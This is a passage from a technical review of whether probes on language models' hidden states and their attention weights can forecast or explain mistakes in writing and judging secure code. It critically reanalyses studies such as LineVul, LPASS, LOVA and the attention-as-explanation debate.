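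For each combination of task, model and language, a probe used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to predict whether the program would both work and be secure. The researchers averaged each task's AUROC over three coding models and up to five languages, then sorted the tasks into two groups by their usual fix. In the input-handling group, untrusted input reaches something sensitive, such as an SQL query, and the fix adds a check or a transformation. In the insecure-defaults group, the fix changes one setting, such as an algorithm or a key size.

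| | Input handling | Insecure defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Mean AUROC, working and secure | 0.753 (9 tasks) | 0.674 (9 tasks) |
| Highest | resource exhaustion, 0.857 | AES encryption, 0.761 |
| Second highest | command injection, 0.830 | file permissions, 0.728 |
| Second lowest | eval injection, 0.706 | signature verification, 0.588 |
| Lowest | XPath injection, 0.640 | DSA keys, 0.584 |
| Mean AUROC, working only | 0.731 (11 tasks) | 0.675 (8 tasks) |

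The input-handling task has the higher AUROC in 68 of the 81 possible comparisons between the groups (p = 0.009, one-sided). Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that a model determines a function's structure, including whether it will contain a check, before it starts writing. The model may determine a key size only when it reaches that argument, so the end of the prompt contains little information about it.

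They point out that the two outliers fit this account. Secure AES encryption takes several statements, so it resembles a structural decision, while the fix for XPath injection only changes the query string and its arguments. This explanation is reasonable, but they offered it after seeing the scores. They also propose a better test, probing the model while it writes. If the account is right, those probes should recover the missing signal for insecure defaults and gain little on input handling.

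The p-value depends a good deal on the grouping, which the researchers chose by hand. Regular-expression denial of service, in which an attacker's text makes a pattern match run for a very long time, is in the insecure-defaults group but could reasonably count as input handling. So could failure to verify a signature, which is often a missing check. Moving the first class changes p to about 0.03, and moving both changes it to about 0.10.

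Much of the pattern also has little to do with security. When the probes predicted only whether the program would work, input-handling tasks still scored higher (p = 0.031). On the fifteen tasks that appear in both analyses, the gap between the groups is 0.054 with security in the target and 0.035 without it, and the rank correlation between the two sets of task scores is 0.83. A typo's effect on the program may simply be easier to predict in some tasks than in others.

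Each row is a single programming task, not a whole vulnerability class. For example, two of the nine input-handling rows are different tasks from the same class, CWE-918 (tricking a server into sending requests to an address the attacker chose). A second SQL injection task could have quite a different AUROC from the first.

### Predictable failures and frequent failures

A high AUROC means that a probe can distinguish attempts that will fail from those that will succeed, but it doesn't measure how many will fail. A model that fails on 15% of prompt versions and one that fails on 85% can both have an AUROC of 0.75. Sternfeld and colleagues trained a probe only where at least 10% of the edits changed the outcome. If a model wrote insecure code for every version of a prompt, the probe had no difference in outcomes to learn from, so the results leave out the most consistent failures.

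How often models write insecure code in a given class also varies widely between studies. In *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion* (2025), cross-site scripting, code injection and unsafe deserialisation are among the safest classes, with the median model writing secure code 85% to 90% of the time. In Yan and Yao's tests, Llama 3.1 8B wrote vulnerable code in 51% to 65% of cases for the same three classes, so a probe's score for a class can't forecast both results.

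Yan and Yao's data also show that classes that are easier to read inside a model do not always have lower failure rates. Nearly all of Llama's attention heads carry a readable signal for certificate validation, and the model gets it wrong only 6% of the time. But the model fails less often on path traversal (33%), for which no single head carries a comparable signal, than on unsafe deserialisation (65%), which some heads do encode.

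Sternfeld and colleagues' explanation distinguishes between early and late decisions in writing code. A model that judges code with a one-word verdict has already read the finished code, including the key size, and has no later choices to make. The distinction might apply to a model that reasons at length first, but nobody has shown this for vulnerability verdicts.

*ZeroFalse* (2025) had models decide whether warnings from a static analyser were false alarms. The strongest models were close to perfect on SQL and command injection. On weak cryptography, GPT-5 and Grok 4 kept high scores while others fell to nearly zero. These results roughly match the two groups above, with injection easier than cryptography, but the studies used different models and tasks, and the difficulty of weak cryptography depended on the model.

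### Estimating a detector's score before training it

*LPASS* comes closer to a forecast. It estimates how well a model will identify vulnerability classes after fine-tuning, without doing the fine-tuning. The study used two small models, BERT and Gemma 2B, and 12 classes from three C and C++ datasets.

Its probes don't predict vulnerabilities. They predict two measures of how complicated a function is: cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through the code, and Halstead difficulty, which depends on its operators and operands. The idea is that a model whose hidden states capture the structure of code will probably make a better detector. The estimate for a new dataset *D* is

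estimated score(*D*) = probe accuracy(*D*) + β

where β comes from other datasets, *D*′, on which the researchers have already fine-tuned the model:

β = actual score(*D*′) − probe accuracy(*D*′)

Suppose the probe predicts complexity correctly for 50% of functions in the old datasets, and the fine-tuned detector's precision on them is 85%. Then β is 35 points. If the probe's accuracy on a new dataset is 46%, the forecast precision is 81%.

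LPASS holds out each dataset in turn and reports an average error of 8.68% for precision. A simpler forecast, which ignores the probe and predicts that precision on the held-out dataset will equal the average of the other two, does about as well. For the uncompressed BERT, this forecast misses by 4.5 points on average, compared with 5 for the cyclomatic complexity probe and 7 for the Halstead probe. For Gemma, it misses by 7.8 points, compared with 11 and 9. The comparison is approximate because the reported errors cover only the eight classes that all three datasets share, but it gives no sign that the probes improve the forecast.

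LPASS also makes no forecast for individual classes. It computes probe accuracy for each class, then averages the results into a single estimate per dataset. After fine-tuning, the detectors' precision was about 75% to 78% for CWE-119 (memory buffer errors) and CWE-20 (improper input validation), but 83% to 89% for out-of-bounds reads and writes. The researchers attribute the lower precision to CWE-119 and CWE-20 being broad categories that contain many others. They don't report whether probe accuracy was also lower for those two classes.

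Even that check might reveal little about vulnerabilities, because of how the study seems to have labelled its data. The study lists over 76,000 PrimeVul functions in ten classes, but PrimeVul has only 6,968 vulnerable functions. Most of the labelled functions must therefore be benign, perhaps ones changed in a security fix. A detector trained on them may partly learn which projects or fixes the functions come from.

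### Nine classes with both measurements

Yu and colleagues ran the closest thing to a direct test, although that wasn't their aim. They measured the accuracy of a probe and of the model's own verdicts on the same nine classes, for several sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder. If low separability caused wrong verdicts, the classes with the lowest probe accuracy would also have the least accurate verdicts.

Each class falls into one of four groups, depending on whether its probe is good and whether the model's verdicts are good. The table groups the 7B model's results this way, counting a probe as good above 75% accuracy and verdicts as good above 60%. These cut-offs are arbitrary.

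| | Verdicts good | Verdicts poor |
|---|---|---|
| Probe good | The answer reflects what the probe finds. Expect few errors. **One class:** command injection | The signal doesn't reach the answer, or the probe learned it from the labels. Expect errors that the probe's score would not forecast. **Five classes:** path traversal, cross-site scripting, SQL injection, integer overflow, out-of-bounds write |
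| Probe poor | The model relies on something the probe misses, such as a nonlinear pattern or written reasoning. Expect fewer errors than the probe's score suggests. **No classes** | Neither finds the flaw, or the function's text doesn't contain enough information. Expect errors that the probe's score would forecast. **Three classes:** out-of-bounds read, use after free, null pointer dereference |

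Separability can forecast poor verdicts only if most classes fall in the top-left and bottom-right cells, and here only four of the nine do. Predicting poor verdicts for every class would have been right for eight of the nine.

The remedy also depends on the cell. For a class in the top right, it might help to improve the prompt or to use a probe's output instead of the model's verdict. For a class in the bottom right, the model may need more context, such as the code that calls the function.

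Cut-offs discard information, so the next table compares the full rankings. It gives the rank correlation between probe accuracy and average verdict accuracy, calculated from Yu and colleagues' per-class results. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means they are reversed.

| Model | Rank correlation over nine classes |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | −0.22 |
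| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | −0.38 |

None of these correlations is statistically significant, and they depend on how the analysis is done. The 14B model often gave no usable answer, and leaving those cases out changes its correlation to about 0.3. Yu and colleagues also trained a second set of probes, which differs from the first in whether the probes compress the hidden states first. With the second set, the 3B model's correlation falls from 0.69 to 0.32.

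The differences in probe scores between classes may be due to chance. If each score comes from about ten test functions, chance alone would give the 7B model's scores a standard deviation of about 13 points, even if the probe were equally good on every class. The actual standard deviation is 10.5 points. These data can neither show nor rule out that separability forecasts errors.

### Why a useful forecast must reach unlabelled classes

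Measuring a probe's accuracy on a class requires labelled examples of that class. Running the model on the same examples and counting its wrong verdicts is simpler and measures its errors directly. Separability could still help to explain the errors, or save money when each verdict requires a long agent run or a fine-tuned model, which is the case LPASS was designed for.

A more useful forecast would be about classes with no vulnerability labels. Researchers could train an error predictor on some classes, using hidden states to estimate the probability that each verdict is wrong. They would then apply it to *n* functions from a new class *k* and average the results:

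forecast error(*k*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ P(verdict *i* is wrong | *hᵢ*)

Forecasting which classes a model will get wrong is harder than predicting its errors within a class. Suppose a model misjudges 20% of functions in class A and 60% in class B. A predictor could rank every wrong verdict above every correct one within each class, for an AUROC of 1, and still give both classes an average error probability of 40%. Its scores wouldn't show that the model does worse on class B.

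Existing transfer experiments don't answer this question. Wiryadi tested probes on classes absent from training, and Melo and colleagues applied a direction from one family of flaws to another, but both predicted which code was vulnerable rather than where the model would err. Melo and colleagues' direction worked least well on transfers involving injection. If that result forecast model errors, injection flaws would be hard to judge, but the strongest models in *ZeroFalse* judged them well. Campos and colleagues did predict errors, but only for single verdicts on whether a program works, and their trained predictors became less accurate when the programming language changed. Moving to a new vulnerability class could be as large a change.

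### What a proper test would involve

A test of class-level forecasting could use pairs of vulnerable and fixed functions in one programming language, with the same prompt for every pair. For each vulnerability class, researchers would fit the error predictor on the other classes and forecast the error rate of the held-out class. They would then compare the forecast ranking of the classes with the actual ranking.

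When a class is held out for testing, its close relatives should be held out too. If CWE-787 is the test class, training on CWE-119, which contains it, exposes the probe to the same kind of flaw. Wiryadi excluded every test case that shared any label with the training classes. This reduces the overlap, but code injection could still count as unseen after training on the closely related command injection. As with any probe, the training and test data should also come from different projects.

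The choice of error rate matters as well. With equal numbers of vulnerable and fixed functions, the overall error rate is the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate:

error = ½(1 − recall) + ½(false-alarm rate) = ½(1 − net score)

Here the net score is a fraction instead of a number of points, so forecasting overall errors on paired data means forecasting the net score. Forecasting missed flaws alone is much easier, because the flag rate already predicts many of them.

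Any probe would have to beat some cheap alternatives:

- **Flag rate.** This requires running the model on the new class but no labels. Cichoń and Dmitruk show how much of an ordinary detection score it can explain.
- **Programming language.** In Yu and colleagues' data, the 32B model caught far more flaws in the mostly Python classes than in the mostly C ones.
- **Class frequency.** Models may do better on flaws that are common in public code.
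- **Code length and wording.** Long functions may be harder to judge, and a word-count classifier can recognise the kind of code without a language model.
- **Another model's errors.** In Yan and Yao's tests of code writing, Llama and Qwen2.5-Coder both failed most often on unsafe deserialisation and least often on certificate validation. Over all five classes, the rank correlation between their failure rates is 0.70.

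For the 7B model in Yu and colleagues' data, the model's flag rate forecasts its misses better than probe accuracy does. A forecast based on how often the model flags the fixed functions in each class has a correlation of 0.53 with the actual ranking of classes by how many vulnerable functions it misses. Forecasting fewer misses where the probe is more accurate gives only 0.36. Using the flag rate over all the functions in each class, which requires no labels, gives 0.81, but this is partly because the verdicts on vulnerable functions count toward both the flag rate and the misses. Even the 0.36 may reflect programming language, because the probes were more accurate on the mostly Python classes, where the model also missed fewer flaws.

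The most informative result would be the gain from adding hidden states to a forecast that already uses all of these. If the gain were close to zero, there would be no reason to examine the model's internals to make this forecast.

Even a forecast that works has a practical limit, because nobody knows which class of flaw an unaudited function contains, or whether it has one at all. A team could still use the forecast to decide how to review different kinds of code. If a model is likely to miss integer overflows, for example, the team could send code with a lot of arithmetic on sizes to a different tool or a human reviewer.

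### How many classes it needs

A class-level test has only one data point per class, however many functions the class contains. The table shows how strong a rank correlation must be to reach the usual 5% significance level (two-sided).

| Classes | Correlation needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.47 |
| 30 | 0.36 |

With nine classes, as in Yu and colleagues' data, only a very accurate forecast would be distinguishable from chance. With five, it is almost impossible to tell the two apart. Yan and Yao report a correlation of −0.90 across five classes between how often the safe version of a program restructures the vulnerable one and how much an intervention changed the rate of vulnerable code. Chance would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 8% of the time.

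If the true correlation were 0.5, a study would need around 30 classes to have an 80% chance of detecting it, assuming the error rates were exact. Small classes give noisier error rates, which weaken the observed correlation and raise the number of classes needed. Thirty classes with 50 pairs each would take 1,500 pairs. PrimeVul has enough in total, with 5,480, but they are spread unevenly over as many as 140 classes, and the rare classes have far fewer than 50 each. Measuring each net score to within about 5 points would take roughly 400 pairs per class, or 12,000 for 30 classes.

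Testing ten models on the same nine classes gives 90 error rates but still only nine independent classes, so the extra models add less evidence than they seem to. If out-of-bounds reads are badly labelled, for example, all ten models will appear to do badly on them.

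## Can attention show why a model missed a flaw?

Attention weights show which tokens a model drew on, but nobody appears to have shown that low attention to a flaw predicts a miss. Models can catch flaws while giving the flawed lines little attention, and most studies that rank lines by attention exclude flaws the model missed. Tracing a wrong answer to individual attention heads looks more promising, although the clearest example involves an acronym task rather than code.

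### From attention weights to line scores

An attention head computes three vectors from each token's hidden state: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*. The weight that token *i* gives to token *j* depends on how well the query of *i* matches the key of *j*:

αᵢⱼ = exp(*qᵢ*·*kⱼ* / √*d*) / Σₛ exp(*qᵢ*·*kₛ* / √*d*)

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors. The head's output for token *i* is the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ αᵢⱼ*vⱼ*. The weight αᵢⱼ therefore determines how much of token *j*'s value the head passes on, but not what that value contains.

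*LineVul* (Fu and Tantithamthavorn, 2022) uses these weights to rank lines of code. It fine-tunes CodeBERT, a small code model, to flag vulnerable C and C++ functions. It then adds up the attention each token receives, adds up those totals for each line, and ranks the lines by the result. The totals must use attention received because the weights a token gives out sum to 1 in every head, so adding those would rank lines only by how many tokens they contain.

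The table applies this to `get_value`, the C function from the opening section whose check on `index` has no lower limit. The weights are invented and show how the last token of the prompt might distribute its attention in one head.

| Part of the input | Tokens | Attention | Share without the start marker | Share per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 1 | 0.60 | – | – |
| Line 1, the function's name and arguments | 16 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.025 |
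| Line 2, `if (index < len) {` | 7 | 0.07 | 0.175 | 0.025 |
| Line 3, `return array[index];` | 6 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Lines 4 to 6 | 6 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.021 |

Line 1 receives the most total attention, mainly because it is the longest, while line 3 receives the most attention per token. Neither ranking puts the `if` line first, although the fix changes that line.

The missing condition has no token, so the model can't attend to it. An annotator has to choose a line to represent the flaw, either the `if` line, which the fix changes, or the array access, where the bad read happens. The same attention weights look worse if the annotator chooses the `if` line than if they choose the array access.

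### Uninformative first tokens

In the example, the start marker gets 60% of the weight, and this pattern is common in real heads. The weights must add up to 1, so they have to go somewhere even when no token is relevant. In models that generate text, the first token is available to every later one, and its value vector is usually so small that attending to it has little effect. A weight of 0.6 on a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.06 to the head's output, while a weight of 0.07 on a value vector of length 3 adds one of length 0.21.

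Researchers call such tokens attention sinks. The simplest correction is to drop the first token and rescale the remaining weights, as in the table's fourth column. *Dissecting the Black Box* masks the first token before it compares the heads of a small Gemma model. This may not be enough, because *Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, found other tokens that keep attracting attention as the model writes, whatever the context. Many of them lack the very large hidden-state values that often mark a sink, so a filter based on those values would miss them. Another correction is to run the model on two nearly identical prompts and subtract one set of attention weights from the other, which cancels any sink that stays constant.

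### Tracing information through layers, gradients and heads

By a middle layer, the tokens have exchanged information. The hidden state at the `]` of `array[index]` may contain a good deal about the comparison one line above, so attention to `]` may also draw on that comparison. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, notes that raw attention does not fully explain predictions, so researchers have developed several replacements for it.

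Attention rollout traces the weights back to the input. It averages the heads in each layer to get a matrix *A*, mixes in the identity matrix *I* because each token also keeps its own hidden state, and multiplies the layers:

*R* = *Â*_L ⋯ *Â*₂*Â*₁,  where *Â* = ½(*A* + *I*)

Suppose the last token puts 0.8 of its layer 2 attention on `]`, `]` puts 0.9 of its layer 1 attention on `<`, and the last token never attends to `<` directly. The last token's raw attention to `<` is zero, while rollout assigns `<` a score of 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18. But rollout leaves out the value vectors, and it can't distinguish a token that pushed the verdict towards "vulnerable" from one that pushed it the other way.

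The gradient of the margin (the score for "vulnerable" minus the score for "not vulnerable") with respect to an attention weight is the rate at which the margin would change if that weight rose slightly, so its sign shows which verdict the attention favours. Gradient-weighted attention multiplies each weight by its gradient. In the example, suppose the gradient is 2 for the array access and −4 for the `if` line. The access then scores 0.12 × 2 = 0.24, and the `if` line scores 0.07 × (−4) = −0.28. The `if` line has the larger effect despite getting less attention, and it favours the wrong verdict, perhaps because the model treats any bounds check as a sign of safe code. The raw weights would not show the size or direction of this effect. *Explainable Vulnerability Detection in C/C++ Using Edge-Aware Graph Attention Networks* (2025) uses attention and gradients together to explain its verdicts,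 though its detector works on a graph of the program and is not a language model.

Integrated gradients don't use attention weights. They compare the input *x* with a neutral baseline *x*′, such as a row of padding tokens, and average the gradient along the straight line between the two:

IGᵢ = (*xᵢ* − *xᵢ*′) ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*xᵢ* dα

Averaging gradients helps when a score has levelled off. If *f* equals *x* up to *x* = 1 and is flat after that, the gradient at *x* = 2 is zero even though *x* matters. The average gradient between a baseline of 0 and *x* = 2 is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct contribution of 1.

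A further method divides the output among attention heads instead of tokens. The model's final scores are approximately a sum of contributions from its components, so a head with output *h* contributes

contribution to token *k* = *W*[*k*]·*h*

where *W*[*k*] is the vector the model uses to score token *k*. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) use this in *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*. For a yes-or-no verdict, one would replace *W*[*k*] with the difference between the vectors for the two answers. If three heads then contribute 0.5, 0.3 and −1.4 to the margin, the head with −1.4 is the place to start looking for the cause of a miss. The method captures what a head wrote as well as where it attended, but not the indirect effect of an early head on later ones.

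### How well attention finds the flawed lines

Fu and Tantithamthavorn tested their ranking on BigVul, using only vulnerable functions that LineVul had correctly flagged. The ten highest-ranked lines included a flawed line in 65% of these functions, compared with 52% to 58% for integrated gradients and similar methods.

Those figures are less impressive than they sound. *If LLMs Would Just Look* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a sample of BigVul functions that average 60 lines, four of them flawed. Ten lines drawn at random from such a function include a flawed one 53% of the time. LineVul does better on the number of sound lines a reviewer must read before reaching a flawed one, with a median of 1, compared with 3 to 4 for the other methods and about 9 for a random order.

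There is also reason to doubt that LineVul's predictions depended much on the flaws. Its F1 for classifying whole functions was 0.91. Steenhoek, Sharmin and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?*, fine-tuned LineVul on the same split of BigVul but reduced all whitespace to single spaces, and its F1 was only 0.39. The two runs may have differed in other ways, but the drop suggests that the original model relied heavily on the code's layout.

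Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, measured how closely line scores match the flawed lines. They scale each line's score *r* to between 0 and 1, set *g* to 1 for flawed lines and 0 for the others, and compute

alignment = Σ min(*rₗ*, *gₗ*) / Σ max(*rₗ*, *gₗ*)

In the `get_value` example, the scores without the start marker, each divided by the highest, are 1 for line 1, 0.44 for the `if` line, 0.75 for the array access and 0.31 for the last three lines together. With the `if` line as the flaw, the alignment is 0.44 / (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.31) = 0.14.

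Real models scored about the same. The table shows six models that Pintore and colleagues fine-tuned on BigVul or Devign and tested on BigVul.

| Training data | Model | F1 | Alignment, first-layer attention | Alignment, last-layer attention | Alignment, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.124 | 0.094 | 0.114 |
| BigVul | LineVul | 0.91 | 0.121 | 0.099 | 0.096 |
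| BigVul | CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.122 | 0.112 | 0.078 |
| Devign | CodeBERT | 0.13 | 0.118 | 0.101 | 0.105 |
| Devign | LineVul | 0.11 | 0.128 | 0.091 | 0.112 |
| Devign | CodeT5 | 0.10 | 0.134 | 0.092 | 0.138 |

The models' F1 ranges from 0.10 to 0.93, but the alignment between their first-layer attention and the flawed lines hardly changes. Flagging every function in this test set would give an F1 of 0.10, so the models trained on Devign could barely tell vulnerable functions from sound ones. Yet their attention matched the flawed lines as well as the best detectors' attention did. When Pintore and colleagues included the models they trained on PrimeVul, they found a negative rank correlation between F1 and alignment of about −0.61, but it was not statistically significant with so few models.

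Even the alignment of 0.12 may be little better than what uniform scores would produce. If every line scored 1, the alignment would equal the share of flawed lines. Fu and Tantithamthavorn report a median share of 7% in BigVul's vulnerable functions, with a quarter of the functions above 20%, so the average alignment with uniform scores could easily be around 0.1.

Pintore and colleagues conclude that lines without a flaw drive most verdicts, which points to spurious correlations in the training data. This is likely in some cases, but low alignment doesn't prove it. Whether a `strcpy` call overflows depends on the size of the buffer, which another line sets. A careful reader would check both lines, but the dataset marks only the call.

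### Potentially vulnerable statements and buggy paths

Steenhoek and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing attention with two broader targets. Potentially vulnerable statements are operations that can go wrong, such as array accesses, pointer dereferences, arithmetic and calls to `malloc` or `strcpy`. Buggy paths are sequences of statements that the static analyser Infer reports as leading to a fault.

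The researchers fine-tuned four models (CodeBERT, LineVul, UniXcoder and CodeT5) on four datasets and used three methods. They averaged the results of four standard attribution tools, ranked tokens by attention, and computed an interaction matrix, which estimates which token a model will attend to soon after another. For each method, they took as many top tokens as the target contains, then divided the number of tokens shared by the two sets by the number in their union.

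The median overlap with potentially vulnerable statements was between 10% and 20% for attention and for the attribution tools, and at most about 10% for the interaction matrix. An overlap of 10% to 20% means that roughly a fifth to a third of the top tokens belonged to such statements. For buggy paths, the median was below 7% for every method. Learning these paths should have helped the models predict the dataset's labels, which were also based on Infer's reports.

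Each model tended to align better on the datasets where its F1 was higher. Steenhoek and colleagues conclude that better-performing models aligned better, but the comparison is mostly between datasets, which differ in ways that affect both alignment and F1.

| Dataset | Share vulnerable | F1 of the four models | F1 from flagging everything | Potentially vulnerable statements per function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
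| D2A | 53% | 0.57–0.68 | 0.70 | 111 |
| Devign | 46% | 0.54–0.59 | 0.63 | 94 |
| ReVeal | 10% | 0.41–0.43 | 0.18 | 33 |
| Big-Vul | 6% | 0.39–0.41 | 0.11 | 56 |

The models had their highest F1 on D2A and Devign, but flagging every function as vulnerable would have scored higher there. They beat that baseline only on ReVeal and Big-Vul, where their attention aligned less with potentially vulnerable statements. Functions in D2A and Devign also contain more of these statements, which probably makes overlap by chance more common. So this evidence does not show that attending to potentially vulnerable statements makes a detector better.

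Attending to these statements would not be enough, because the fixed `get_value` has the same array access as the original. D2A's vulnerable and sound functions also contain almost the same number of such statements, with an average of 111.1 in vulnerable functions and 111.4 in sound ones.

The researchers then tried to improve alignment by copying the potentially vulnerable statements to the front of the input. F1 rose in 11 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, by up to 9.6 points. Attention alignment with those statements rose in all 16, by 51% to 232%, but part of that increase is automatic because the researchers counted the copied tokens as part of the target, which made the target larger. Alignment rose even in the five combinations where F1 fell. CodeBERT's F1 on Devign, for example, dropped from 0.57 to 0.53. Alignment with buggy paths, however, got worse.

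### Telling a model which line to look at

Li and colleagues ran a more direct experiment on a single program. They inserted a flaw at line 70 of code that had none, then asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model which lines were vulnerable. It wrongly named lines 18, 82 and 92. Those three lines had received more attention than the others, and line 70 had received little.

They then added an instruction to pay attention to line 70. Attention to the line rose, and the model identified the flaw. When they gave the same instruction for the original program, attention to line 70 rose only slightly and the model did not report a flaw there.

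The result fits the idea that the model missed the flaw because it gave the line too little attention. But the instruction that redirected its attention also told the model which line to suspect, so it had to judge only that line instead of searching the whole program. The extra attention could be a result of this easier task rather than the reason the model succeeded. Attention was also high on the lines the model wrongly named. It followed the model's answer in both cases, as one would expect if attention accompanies the answer without causing it.

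Li and colleagues built a tool, LOVA, on this observation. It runs the model once without highlighting any line, then once for each line with an instruction to attend to that line. For each highlighted run, it adds up the last token's attention to each line, across heads and the line's tokens, and subtracts the totals from the first run. A small trained network then uses these differences to estimate which lines contain a flaw.

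| Dataset | F1, LOVA | F1, direct question | First choice right, LOVA | First choice right, direct question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul (C functions) | 0.20 | 0.13 | 25% | 21% |
| CVEFixes (C files) | 0.16 | 0.05 | 36% | 5% |
| CVEFixes (Python files) | 0.18 | 0.07 | 20% | 13% |
| CVEFixes (Java files) | 0.21 | 0.09 | 36% | 11% |
| SmartFix (Solidity contracts) | 0.80 | 0.06 | 81% | 26% |

LOVA helps most with long inputs. But its network trains on labelled examples and the prompted model gets none, so comparing them has the same weakness as comparing probes with verdicts. On SmartFix, which has only five simple types of flaw, asking the model to reason in steps raised F1 from 0.06 to 0.35 without any training. LOVA also assumes that every input contains a flaw, and nobody has reported how it scores code whose flaws have been fixed.

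### Is attention an explanation at all?

Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention can explain a model's answers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention explains a prediction, it should agree with other measures of word importance, and changing the attention should change the prediction. They tested this on models with one attention layer on top of a recurrent network, which reads text in sequence. The tasks included classifying film reviews and medical notes.

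They ranked words by attention and by gradients and found that the two rankings agreed only weakly. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged between 0.08 and 0.47 across datasets. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simpler one that processes each word separately, τ rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspect that the recurrent network lowers agreement by mixing information between words before attention is applied, so the weight at a word's position doesn't measure attention to that word alone.

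Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the model fixed. Shuffling the weights at random often made little difference to the output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01, and usually found some. In one negative film review, the model attended to "waste", but it gave the same score when they made it attend to "was" instead.

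Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation, and that a fair test must involve the whole model. A model computes its attention weights together with everything else, so weights that somebody substitutes afterwards may be ones it would never produce. They proposed four tests:

- replacing the learned weights with equal ones, to see whether attention matters for the task;
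- retraining with different random seeds, to see how much the weights vary anyway;
- training a complete model to attend differently while making the same predictions;
- freezing the weights from one model and using them in another, to see whether they carry useful information.

Researchers could sometimes train a model to match another's predictions with very different attention weights, but those weights did poorly when frozen and reused. The original model's weights therefore contain information about the task that the alternatives lack.

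Both findings can be true because they answer different questions. Wiegreffe and Pinter show that learned attention can indicate which words are informative, while Jain and Wallace show that a prediction often doesn't depend on that attention. Explaining a miss by attention means claiming that the model would have caught the flaw had it attended differently, so we need evidence that the prediction depends on attention. Jain and Wallace did not test today's language models, but their explanation for the weak agreement should apply to these models at least as strongly, because they also mix information between tokens and do so over dozens of layers.

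Their main exception was a model that had to recognise diabetes in medical notes. A few words were nearly enough to determine the answer, and changing the attention did change positive predictions. The same might be true of flaws with a telltale call, such as insecure deserialisation, but a missing permission check has no such word. Nobody seems to have tested this.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that anyone who wants to know which input tokens mattered should use methods designed for that purpose, such as integrated gradients. In LineVul's results, attention found flawed lines more often than those methods did, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the argument, because finding the flaw and explaining the model's verdict are separate goals. If a model flags a function because of its formatting, an accurate explanation should point to the formatting and would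 therefore score badly at finding the flaw. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) is more favourable to attention and suggests that it can reveal when a model focuses on the wrong part of the input, provided the right part is already known.

### An error traced to one attention head

García-Carrasco and colleagues avoided much of this dispute by measuring what each head contributes to the answer. They use "vulnerabilities" to mean weaknesses in a model rather than in code. They studied how GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads, completes three-letter acronyms. For example, it should follow "The Chief Executive Officer (CE" with "O".

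García-Carrasco and colleagues first replaced each head's output with its output from a different prompt, which showed that three heads mattered most for the third letter. They then searched for third words that made the model answer wrongly and collected 1,000 such prompts. Words beginning with A and S were far more common in these prompts than in the original data. Head 10.10 lowered the correct letter's score relative to the other letters more than any other head did. When they compared its output with the vectors for all the capital letters, they found that it promoted Q whether the correct letter was A or S.

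This result shows errors concentrated in certain categories and traces many of them to a single component, which is what one would want for vulnerability classes. Attention weights alone would have shown which word head 10.10 attended to, but not that it favoured Q. A similar study of code could collect missed integer overflows and missed SQL injections and check whether the same heads push the model towards "not vulnerable" in both cases.

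Using attention to explain why a model missed a flaw would probably be harder than using it to explain an acronym error. An acronym depends on one letter of one word, whereas a verdict on code may depend on many tokens and several stages of processing. The acronym errors also came from a search designed to produce them, so they may not resemble ordinary mistakes. García-Carrasco and colleagues do not report whether correcting head 10.10 removes the errors, which would be the best evidence that the head causes them.

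### Attribution in newer code models

Most of the detectors above are small and old. The largest recent study is about repairing bugs, not detecting flaws. In *How Do LLMs Read Bug Reports?*, Ehsani, Manotas and colleagues (2026) gave 319 Python and Java bugs, each with the faulty function and a bug report, to Claude Sonnet 4, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-32B. They measured what they call attention by removing parts of the report and checking how much the model's repair changed, rather than by using attention weights, so the method also works for models whose internals are not public.

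The description of the bug had more influence in successful repairs, while the software's version numbers often had more influence in failed ones. The description's influence separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77, depending on the model. This may be partly an artefact, because Ehsani and colleagues scale the scores to add up to 100 within each report. If a report contains only a description, the description automatically scores 100. If such reports tend to describe simpler bugs, the score would predict success without measuring how the model uses the report.

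The study also removed single sentences and pieces of code from the reports given to Qwen3-32B. Repairs that depended on several parts of the report succeeded more often (odds ratio 2.07), and those that depended on one part less often (0.40). Adjusting for the difficulty of the bugs barely changed these figures. In 64 cases, removing any one part made no difference, and this had no clear relation to success. The study shows only an association, since a model may draw on more of the report because it has already understood the bug.

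Researchers could run a simple equivalent test on vulnerability verdicts by deleting or neutralising one line of code at a time, recording how much the margin changes, and checking whether wrong verdicts depend on fewer lines than right ones. Unlike a comparison with the flawed line, this test doesn't require knowing where the flaw is.

### Does low attention to a flaw predict a miss?

Attention may not show why a model missed a flaw, as two functions from Pintore and colleagues' tests illustrate. One copies a name into a buffer with `strcpy` without checking that it fits. A CodeBERT model correctly flagged the function but gave most of its attention to other lines, including a safe call to `memcpy`. The other function makes a memory region executable when it should not be. The same model missed this flaw and gave almost all its attention to a different line. Attention to the flaw was low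 in both functions, so a reader could not have used it to distinguish the correct detection from the miss.

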